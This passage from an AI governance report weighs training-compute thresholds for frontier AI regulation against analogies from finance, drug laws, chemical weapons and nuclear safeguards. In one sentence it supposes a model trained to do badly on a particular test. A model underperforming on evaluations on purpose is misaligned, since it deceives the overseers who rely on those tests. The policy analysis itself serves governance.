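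Europe's new Product Liability Directive has a better test for this purpose. It treats a business as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. A change can count as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, regardless of how much computing it took. A company that sells a lightly retrained model could therefore be liable for injuries the model causes. A company that sells a wrapper is the manufacturer of that software, and the model's developer may share the liability if the model was defective. But the directive helps only after an injury, and its exemption for free, non-commercial software covers many wrappers.

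Legislators could give modifiers and wrapper authors duties that apply before any harm occurs. Williams and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, would start with voluntary guidance for these businesses and stronger duties on the original developers, and regulate the businesses directly only later. That order spares thousands of small firms whose products add no danger. But the original developer would have to anticipate what others will build, and it may never see a wrapper that runs on a downloaded copy of its model.

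## Whether numerical thresholds keep their meaning

A threshold of 10^26 operations is useful only while models above it tend to be more dangerous than models below it. Better methods and cheaper computing both weaken this link between computation and danger, and estimates of how quickly vary widely.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers can use training compute as an early trigger because a company can work it out from the size of the planned model and the amount of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that makes:

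6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

A regulator can therefore demand protection against theft before there is a model to steal.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several other reasons. Outsiders can check how much compute a developer used without seeing its code or data, because computing takes equipment and time. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting its training compute would generally make the whole model worse. Finally, a high threshold spares small firms, because training costs rise with compute. In 2024, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25.

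Heim and Koessler still call compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more danger, but each step has exceptions. They would use a threshold mainly to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would determine most of the safeguards.

Estimates are much less exact when a developer keeps its figures secret. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. It inferred some of the figures from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known compute. For one of these models, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

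In practice, governments rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking this information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cites poor compliance with an earlier AI rule in New York.

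### How quickly the required computing falls

Researchers measure progress in efficiency by how much less training compute newer models need to match an older one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts the fall at only 1.6-fold a year, but for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data.

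Other estimates are far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each score on a general index with the least compute. A reply to the post on LessWrong said 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

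If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first needed 10^26 operations will need 10^25 after ln 10 / ln r years. That is about 2.1 years if r is 3, and one year if r is 10, which is Epoch's best guess.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Study of 231 language models, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
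| Threefold, for comparison | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

Epoch's own range runs from 3.3 years down to 7 months.

A regulator cares whether somebody can reach a dangerous capability by any method, including better data, post-training and distillation. The lower estimates leave out much of this, so the higher ones are closer to what the regulator needs to know, but they are less reliable. Epoch AI warns that estimates like MIRI's often depend on a handful of models, and that developers tune models to do well on benchmarks. Its own tenfold figure is one researcher's informed guess. Even so, this evidence gives a legislature almost no reason to expect its threshold to last for a decade.

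Small developers may benefit less from this progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design that language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI reports, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, much of the progress is available only to developers with a lot of computing power. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23.

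Cheaper chips add to the effect. Heim and Koessler cite a study in which the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. If required compute also falls threefold each year, a capability that cost $70 million in 2024 would need a tenth of the operations 2.1 years later, and each operation would cost half as much. The total cost would be about $3.5 million.

### Computing that the number leaves out

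A newer model can also be better than its predecessor despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 used roughly 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold of 10^26 when OpenAI released it as its leading model in August 2025. This may have been an exception, since Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

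The shift towards post-training also makes it harder to decide what computing to count towards a threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and never more than about 14% in the language models they knew of. That advice became less convincing once developers began using large amounts of computing to teach models to reason. Under the EU's AI Act, developers should also count post-training and the generation of artificial training data.

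Distillation is a problem under either method, because a student model's total does not include the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could copy a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 3 × 10^24, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. However, DistilBERT was a small model with a narrow range of skills, and nobody has shown that the ratio applies to frontier models.

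Training thresholds also leave out the compute that a model uses at run time, as Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that increasing training compute by a factor of 10 to 100 reduces the compute needed to run a model by roughly a factor of 10. Conversely, a developer that used ten times as much compute for each answer might need only a tenth to a hundredth of the training compute.

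A company with a million customers would rarely choose a smaller model and spend more on running it, because it would pay the extra cost on every request, but an attacker with one valuable target might. Training compute is therefore a better guide to the danger of a mass-market product than to what a determined user could do with a smaller model.

### Training over the internet

A developer can split a training run among computers in many places. The total number of operations stays the same, so the threshold still applies, but each cloud company sees only its part of the work. Ansari notes that software that recognises AI training becomes less accurate when a developer divides a run among several providers.

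Public experiments with this method are still small. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. It started from a model that Alibaba had already trained, and the distributed part only improved its reasoning. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was more ambitious. Participants who needed nobody's permission to join trained a model with 72 billion parameters from scratch, on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

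6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about one-twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released a year earlier, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, nearly 1,000 times as many.

Distributed training does little to weaken thresholds at this scale, but it could matter more as better methods reduce the compute a capability requires. If required compute falls threefold a year, a capability that first needed 10^26 operations will be achievable in a run the size of Covenant-72B after about 4.9 years, or after 2.3 years if it falls tenfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that small, unmonitored groups of chips could eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It expects compute-based governance to become infeasible in the extreme case where a single consumer graphics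 card is enough.

It can also be unclear who the developer of such a run is. A government could give orders to the team that organised Covenant-72B, but it would have trouble finding an anonymous team, and each participant might have contributed too little to count as a developer.

### How many models are above the line

A fixed threshold misses some dangerous models, and a growing number of other models exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that in April 2025 about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 operations and two had used more than 10^26. They forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 will exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). If the number above 10^25 grew at a constant percentage rate from Epoch's count of 33 in mid-2025 to that forecast, it would reach roughly 65 by the end of 2026.

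The number of models above the 10^26 threshold may grow faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted a model and its post-trained versions once, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more.

The number of companies matters more than the number of models if the rules mostly require company-wide procedures. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, a number a regulator can manage. But one of the 12 was Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which few people would have put among the world's most dangerous AI developers. Its model used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

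In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to doing so.

### Speed limits for supercomputers

The United States once set numerical limits on the speed of computers that companies could export without a licence, because fast computers help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia, or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there.

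Ordinary processors quickly made these limits impractical. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. The computing needed to design a given nuclear weapon did not change over that period. The limit rose because computer makers would otherwise have needed licences for ordinary business machines.

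In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study behind the 1996 limits for offering little evidence that such computers were already too widespread to control. American companies still dominated the market, and Russia, China and India could build only limited machines. But by December 2000 the auditors had concluded that the system was ineffective, because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that exceeded the limit. In 2002 they complained that the administration had raised the limit again without properly analysing the effect on national security.

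While the controls lasted, they made it harder for foreign weapons laboratories to buy the fastest single machines and gave officials a record of who was buying. Enforcement was imperfect, and in 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. It is hard to say how much the controls delayed any weapons programme.

Clustering resembles distributed training, though today's distributed runs are much further from the frontier than the clusters of 2000 were. AI thresholds have an additional problem because an AI developer needs less computing each year for the same capability, whereas a weapons designer in 2002 needed about as much as one in 1996 for the same calculation. Raising an AI threshold to spare ordinary products therefore widens the gap between the threshold and the computing needed for a dangerous capability.

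### Limits on encryption keys

American export rules in the early 1990s treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

The 40-bit limit soon offered users little protection. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days using spare computing time. The government began to allow 56-bit keys in 1997, at first only for companies that promised to give the authorities a way to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

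Anyone who wanted stronger encryption could already get it. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991. Export rules did not restrict books, so its supporters later printed the source code as one, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. In 1999, a survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review. It also removed most restrictions on published source code.

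The limits kept encryption weak in ordinary products for much of the decade, which probably helped intelligence agencies read messages from people who never thought about security. They did little against a careful criminal who used PGP. They also weakened some products at home, because companies often preferred to sell one version everywhere. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick browsers and websites into using export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

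Open-weight models are as hard to recall as the encryption program PGP was. But an AI threshold does not usually make the regulated product worse, whereas a limit on key length made encryption weaker. If a legislature sets an AI threshold too low, the main harm is unnecessary testing and paperwork, unless developers who cross it have to wait for a licence.

### Repairing or replacing the number

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold, but no single number can both exempt small developers and cover every dangerous model. Heim and Koessler explain that better methods are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing a reason to raise it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. If Epoch's tenfold estimate is right, the higher threshold would exempt new models as capable as those that needed 10^26 operations a year earlier.

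Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger, but they can only be run once a model exists, which is too late for some purposes. A developer that learns only after training that its model is covered cannot retroactively protect the training run against theft. A regulator would also need a measure that is easier to apply to decide which models to test.

Thresholds based on spending or revenue can miss a small developer with a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models despite its modest size, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are also small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees. A general revenue threshold could also cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would exclude such a company because it counts only spending on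 AI research.

A relative definition would move automatically with the technology. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would add a median of 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But older models would soon drop out. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 would fall below it. Developers would also have trouble predicting whether the rule would cover them, because that would depend on their competitors' largest runs, which are often secret.

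Bommasani and colleagues also consider counting users, as Europe does for large online platforms. This would identify the models that many people depend on. It would work less well for open-weight models, whose developers often don't know how many people use them.

An outdated threshold does less damage under Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach because it doesn't determine the safeguards by itself. A government can also set a lower threshold for registration than for a licence, since registering a harmless model costs its developer little. This still misses dangerous models below both thresholds. A regulator could look for them by testing the most downloaded open-weight models, whatever their training compute, because basic hacking tests cost little.

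## How finance, drug and chemical weapons law treat activity outside the rule

Any threshold leaves some activity outside it, and people inside have a reason to move there. Financial firms have moved activity outside the rules for decades, and drug makers redesign their products to escape lists of banned substances. The treaty on chemical weapons has to cover poisons that nobody has invented yet. All three fields came to combine a defined boundary with a broader rule.

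### The boundary problem in finance

In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, the economist Goodhart (2008) described how an effective financial rule makes the firms it covers less profitable than competitors just outside it, so business moves to those competitors. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, a 2009 report that Goodhart co-wrote, adds that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not looking for a way around it.

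In good years, money flows to lightly regulated firms that pay higher returns. In a panic, investors move it somewhere protected. The firms they leave then have to sell assets at whatever price they can get, so the regulatory boundary makes the panic worse.

Before 2008, banks moved business across the boundary themselves. Under the international rules of the time, a bank needed at least $8 million of its own capital to hold $100 million of ordinary corporate loans. If it set up a separate company to hold the loans and promised to lend to that company for less than a year at a time, the bank needed little or no capital. When investors stopped funding these companies in 2007, many banks took the assets back, including $49 billion at Citigroup. The banks had in effect kept the risk. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* notes that many supervisors were surprised by how much banks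 relied on these companies.

Money market funds had offered a bank-like service outside bank regulation much earlier. American law once capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, so from 1971 investment companies offered funds that paid market rates and, like bank accounts, let customers withdraw money on any day, at a steady price of $1 a share. The funds grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982, without the capital or deposit insurance that banks had to have.

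In September 2008 a money market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers. This was little more than 1% of the fund, but when Lehman went bankrupt, the fund's share price fell to 97 cents. Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds within a week and moved much of it into funds that held only government debt. On 19 September the US Treasury announced that it would guarantee money market funds, which had never paid for such insurance.

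Governments find it hard to leave buyers of a popular product unprotected, even if they have always said that the buyers bore the risk. In Britain, for example, a property crash in 1973 ruined "fringe banks" outside the main controls. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended supervision to all banks.

### How large the outside has become

Non-banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Non-bank assets grew 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks'.

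That share overstates how much activity has escaped regulation. It includes pension funds and insurers, which have rules of their own, and rising share prices explain most of the growth in funds that hold shares. The FSB's narrower measure covers activities that could fail the way a bank does, such as funds whose investors can all withdraw their money at once. It came to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets. Even this figure may overstate the danger, because it does not account for existing safeguards.

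The evidence of movement is clearer in lending to companies, where American banks' share fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, according to Bowman (2026), *When regulation reshapes markets*. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, considers the reforms after 2008 necessary but thinks some went too far. Banks get better treatment for lending to a private credit fund than for lending directly to a sound company, which gives them a reason to add an intermediary. The Federal Reserve has proposed cutting the weight of loans to sound companies in its capital calculation from 100% to 65%. With an 8% requirement, a bank would then need $5.2 million of capital for a $100 million loan instead of $8 million.

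Acharya and co-authors think "migration" is the wrong word for this, because banks still lend to non-banks and promise them more credit in an emergency. The non-bank takes the first losses if borrowers default, but trouble can then spread back to the banks when non-banks draw on those promises. This is a reason to keep bank rules strict. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has called for tighter bank regulation to limit the risks from non-banks. Bowman agrees with Barr that lending has moved but draws the opposite conclusion.

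### Regulating firms or activities

One response to the boundary problem is an activity-based rule, such as limiting every mortgage to 90% of the value of the house, whether or not the lender is a bank. Borio and colleagues think this works when the activity itself is dangerous and a regulator can control it separately, but not when the danger comes from combining activities, such as promising depositors their money on demand while lending it out for 30 years. In that case, a regulator has to supervise the whole firm.

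Activity rules often have boundaries too. Borio and colleagues note that mortgage limits may in practice apply only to banks. Borrowers can also take a second mortgage or borrow abroad. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* describes a remedy used in several European countries, where a lender can repossess a house only under a first mortgage in the national register. Anyone may still lend outside the rule, but the courts will not help them seize the house. Hadfield's proposal to shut unregistered AI agents out of legal commerce relies on the same kind of pressure.

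US policy has shifted repeatedly on whether to supervise individual non-bank firms or regulate their activities. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, designate individual non-banks for Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. A court overturned MetLife's designation, and GE Capital more than halved its assets to be released from supervision. In 2019 the council decided to designate a firm only if an activities-based approach could not deal with the risk, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains. New guidance in 2023 dropped that priority, and in March 2026 the council proposed to restore it, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The council has not designated a firm for more than a decade, according to American Banker's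 *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

International officials have been more sceptical of relying on activity-based rules. *Fintech regulation* (2021), a Bank for International Settlements paper, finds a strong case for more entity-based rules as technology companies enter finance. Borio and colleagues write that regulators describe their approach to investment funds as activity-based, but that the main requirements apply to each fund's whole balance sheet.

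### What bank rules achieved despite the leaks

The growth of non-banks does not mean that bank regulation failed. By 2017 the largest American banks had more than twice as much high-quality capital, relative to their risks, as in early 2009. When markets seized up in March 2020, the worst strains were in investment funds and bond markets, while the large banks kept lending, helped by enormous government support for their borrowers. *Sense and sensibility in nonbank regulation* (2026), by the FSB's secretary general, lists other recent crises that began outside the banks, including one in September 2022, when funds serving British pension schemes had to sell government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England intervened.

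The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is also evidence for bank regulation. In 2018 Congress had raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and the bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed. The higher threshold was only part of the explanation, because the bank had also managed its risks badly and its supervisors had been slow to act.

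*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* gives another reason to accept activity outside the rule. Regulation aims to stop the most important institutions from failing, so other lenders may safely make the loans those institutions turn down. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development, British regulators were relieved that British banks had not.

This argument doesn't carry over well to AI. A bank regulator can be glad that a bad loan is on someone else's books, but a dangerous AI capability does as much damage outside the perimeter as inside it. Shrinking a company also reduces the danger less in AI. GE Capital became less of a threat when it sold half its assets, but an AI developer that cuts its spending to escape a rule still has the models it has already trained. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the panic that returns money to the banks.

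AI regulation, like financial regulation, can give customers an incentive to move outside the rule. If a licence makes a frontier model slower to arrive or more likely to refuse, some lawful customers will choose an open-weight model, giving open-weight developers more money and attention. Legislators can reduce this effect by putting the boundary where few customers would bother to cross it, or by applying the strictest duties only when the danger is high. But financial regulators have an extra source of control, because most non-banks need credit and payment services from a bank, while someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

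Liberty Street Economics' *Nonbank Subsidiaries and the Hidden Fragility of Internal Capital Markets Reallocation* (2026), from the New York Federal Reserve, reports that bank groups met stricter capital requirements by moving capital from their non-bank companies to their banks. An AI developer could similarly assign its best safety staff to the models that a law covers and leave fewer for its internal research models, which is a reason to audit the whole company.

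### Banning drugs by name, family or effect

Drug makers can respond to a ban by changing the product itself. The table compares three ways to write the law.

| What the law bans | Example | How a seller can avoid it | What a prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named substances | The lists in the UN drug treaties | Alter part of the molecule | The sample is on the list |
| Chemical families | American and Chinese controls on variants of fentanyl | Use an unrelated molecule with a similar effect | The molecule fits the definition |
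| Anything with a given effect | The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | Sell in secret, or claim an exemption | The substance affects the mind and is not exempt |

By the early 2010s, British shops were selling "legal highs", chemicals that imitated cannabis or ecstasy but were not yet on the list of controlled drugs. Parliament responded with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of almost anything that affects the mind. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and it doesn't generally punish possession outside prisons.

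The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, published in November 2018, compared conditions before and after the law. Open sales had largely ended. In the official crime survey for England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had used these substances in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4% in a single year, and from 2.6% to 1.2% among people aged 16 to 24. The timing and the closure of the shops make it likely that the Act contributed to the decline, though a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that it was the cause.

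*Sales of 'legal highs' move to streets following head shop closures*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that much of the remaining trade moved to street dealers, who sold stronger products at higher prices, and that Britain remained one of Europe's main sources of dark web sales. According to UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, the review found continued high use of synthetic cannabis among homeless people and prisoners. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), from Transform, a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, says that use among children had not fallen and that some adults may have switched to other banned drugs. The Act seems to have worked best on casual users, who bought these drugs because a shop sold them.

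Britain also kept its list of named drugs. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, ministers can add a substance to the list once advisers have assessed its harms. Listing brings heavier penalties and makes possession a crime. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, shows why a broad definition may need a list to support it. In 2017 two prosecutions under the Act collapsed after experts testified that the gas might count as an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected that defence, but the government still added the gas to the list in 2023.

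EUDA (2026), the European Union's drugs agency, reports that 50 new substances were detected in Europe for the first time in 2025, bringing the number it monitors to 1,050. The yearly figure was around 100 in 2014 and 2015, so invention has slowed, but the count doesn't measure how many people use each substance or how dangerous it is. EUDA is particularly worried about potent new synthetic opioids. It describes a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch substances to evade each new control.

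### What happened after the fentanyl bans

Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that governments have controlled by name for decades. Chemists made variants that were not on the lists of controlled drugs, and in February 2018 the United States temporarily banned the whole family. China, then the main source, banned the family in May 2019.

Reports of newly invented fentanyl variants fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19, according to American government auditors. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China also dropped sharply, but Mexican criminal groups began making it from Chinese ingredients. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, before falling steeply in 2024. The family-wide ban could do little about the rise in deaths, because fentanyl was already illegal.

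Producers also turned to nitazenes, opioids that differ in structure from fentanyl and can be stronger. Nitazenes made up six of the seven new opioids reported in Europe in 2023, and China banned that family in 2025. The fentanyl controls probably encouraged the switch, although some producers might have tried nitazenes anyway.

A law that named particular AI models would fail faster than a list of banned drugs, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model slightly and rename it. A ban on everything derived from a given set of weights would resemble the ban on the whole fentanyl family, but a developer could avoid it by training a new model from scratch. An effect-based rule would be harder to avoid, but violations would be harder to prove, because a laboratory can test whether a powder acts on the brain, while a model's effects depend on the software around it and the request it receives.

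Drug enforcement can also target a physical supply. Somebody must make and ship every dose, so a seizure removes drugs from the market and can raise the price. Deleting one copy of an AI model leaves all the others. Chips are the nearest equivalent to a drug's supply chain, but they are reusable.

The closure of the British shops suggests that a government could reduce casual use of a harmful AI tool by removing it from app stores and well-known websites. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are probably casual users, and some would give up if the tool were hard to find, but the hospital attacker would look elsewhere.

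### A ban on chemical weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 member states, separates what it bans from what it inspects. The ban covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or research and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A defence laboratory can legally hold a few grams of nerve agent, but no one can legally hold a tonne of it in artillery shells.

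Inspectors could not check every chemical plant for every possible poison, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and a country generally has to declare a plant only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them in a year. The schedules determine who must submit declarations and accept routine inspections, but a chemical can be an illegal weapon even if it isn't on any schedule.

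The Chemical Weapons Convention does not list chlorine in its schedules, and the world uses millions of tonnes of it a year to treat water and make plastics. Dropping it on towns, as investigators concluded Syrian government forces had done, still violated the treaty.

Novichok nerve agents were also missing from the schedules, although the Soviet Union had developed them before the treaty took effect. In March 2018 attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, confirmed what the poison was. The attack was illegal under the purpose-based ban, but at the time no country had a routine duty to declare a laboratory that made small amounts of Novichok for research.

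The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 that October, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). In November 2019 the member states approved this and a second set of changes, which together added five families of chemicals, the first additions since 1997, as Chemistry World reports. The families include Novichoks and carbamates, another group of nerve agents. According to Costanzi Research, listing subjected them to the treaty's strictest declaration and inspection rules from 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

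Less than three months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it was similar in structure to the newly listed agents but was not on the list. The treaty's broad ban covered it anyway, as it had covered the Salisbury poison. The schedules alone would not have covered the poison used in either attack. Inspectors still need them, because the ban alone would give them no practical way to choose which laboratories to visit.

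The combination has worked well against large arsenals, and by July 2023 member states had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. It has done less to stop governments that are willing to lie. The attacks in Syria, in Salisbury and on Navalny all happened despite it.

AI legislation could have the same structure. A compute or spending threshold would decide which developers must report and accept inspections, and a separate ban on harmful conduct would apply to everyone. If the threshold became outdated, some developers might escape inspection, but the ban would still apply to them. Legislators would still need a quick way to update the threshold, because AI capabilities can spread within months, and the treaty's lists didn't cover the agent used in one poisoning until more than two years after the attack.

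The treaty's quantity test would not work for AI. An inspector can ask why a paint factory needs a tonne of nerve-agent ingredients, but one copy of a model is enough for either harmless or harmful use. Most Schedule 1 chemicals also have little commercial value, so strict limits on them cost industry almost nothing, whereas a frontier model is among its developer's most valuable products.

A ban defined by purpose also applies only when someone has the prohibited purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the Hugging Face break-in. To prevent such accidents, a law has to require care regardless of intent, as safety rules for chemical plants do.

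## Why controls held for nuclear material and aircraft, and how far they hold for synthetic DNA

Controls on nuclear material and aircraft have held much better than the boundaries in finance or the lists of banned drugs. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. A passenger boarding a commercial flight is about 39 times less likely to die than one around 1970. Supporters of AI licensing often point to both records. Controls on synthetic DNA are a useful comparison because they are newer and have more gaps.

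### Accounting for plutonium

Making the material for a nuclear bomb is harder than designing the bomb. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. But a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore tracks the material.

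Its inspections, called safeguards, work like an audit. The operator of a plant keeps records, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

A plant that began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 100 kg and shipped 80 kg should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 518 kg, either somebody has taken 2 kg or the measurements are slightly off. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

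The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the agency's figure for plutonium as 8 kg. For uranium-235, the isotope used in most uranium bombs, the figure is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

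These numbers are still useful because a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in the 1970s, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year. But accounting works less well at very large plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

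### The countries that built a bomb anyway

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons since 1970, and Israel probably had them already.

India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty at the time. India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty. North Korea was already a member when inspectors found evidence in 1992 that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The inspectors were right, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

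Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon without being caught. Inspectors visited the sites it declared and found little wrong, while Iraq ran a large secret programme elsewhere. Other governments learned the full extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

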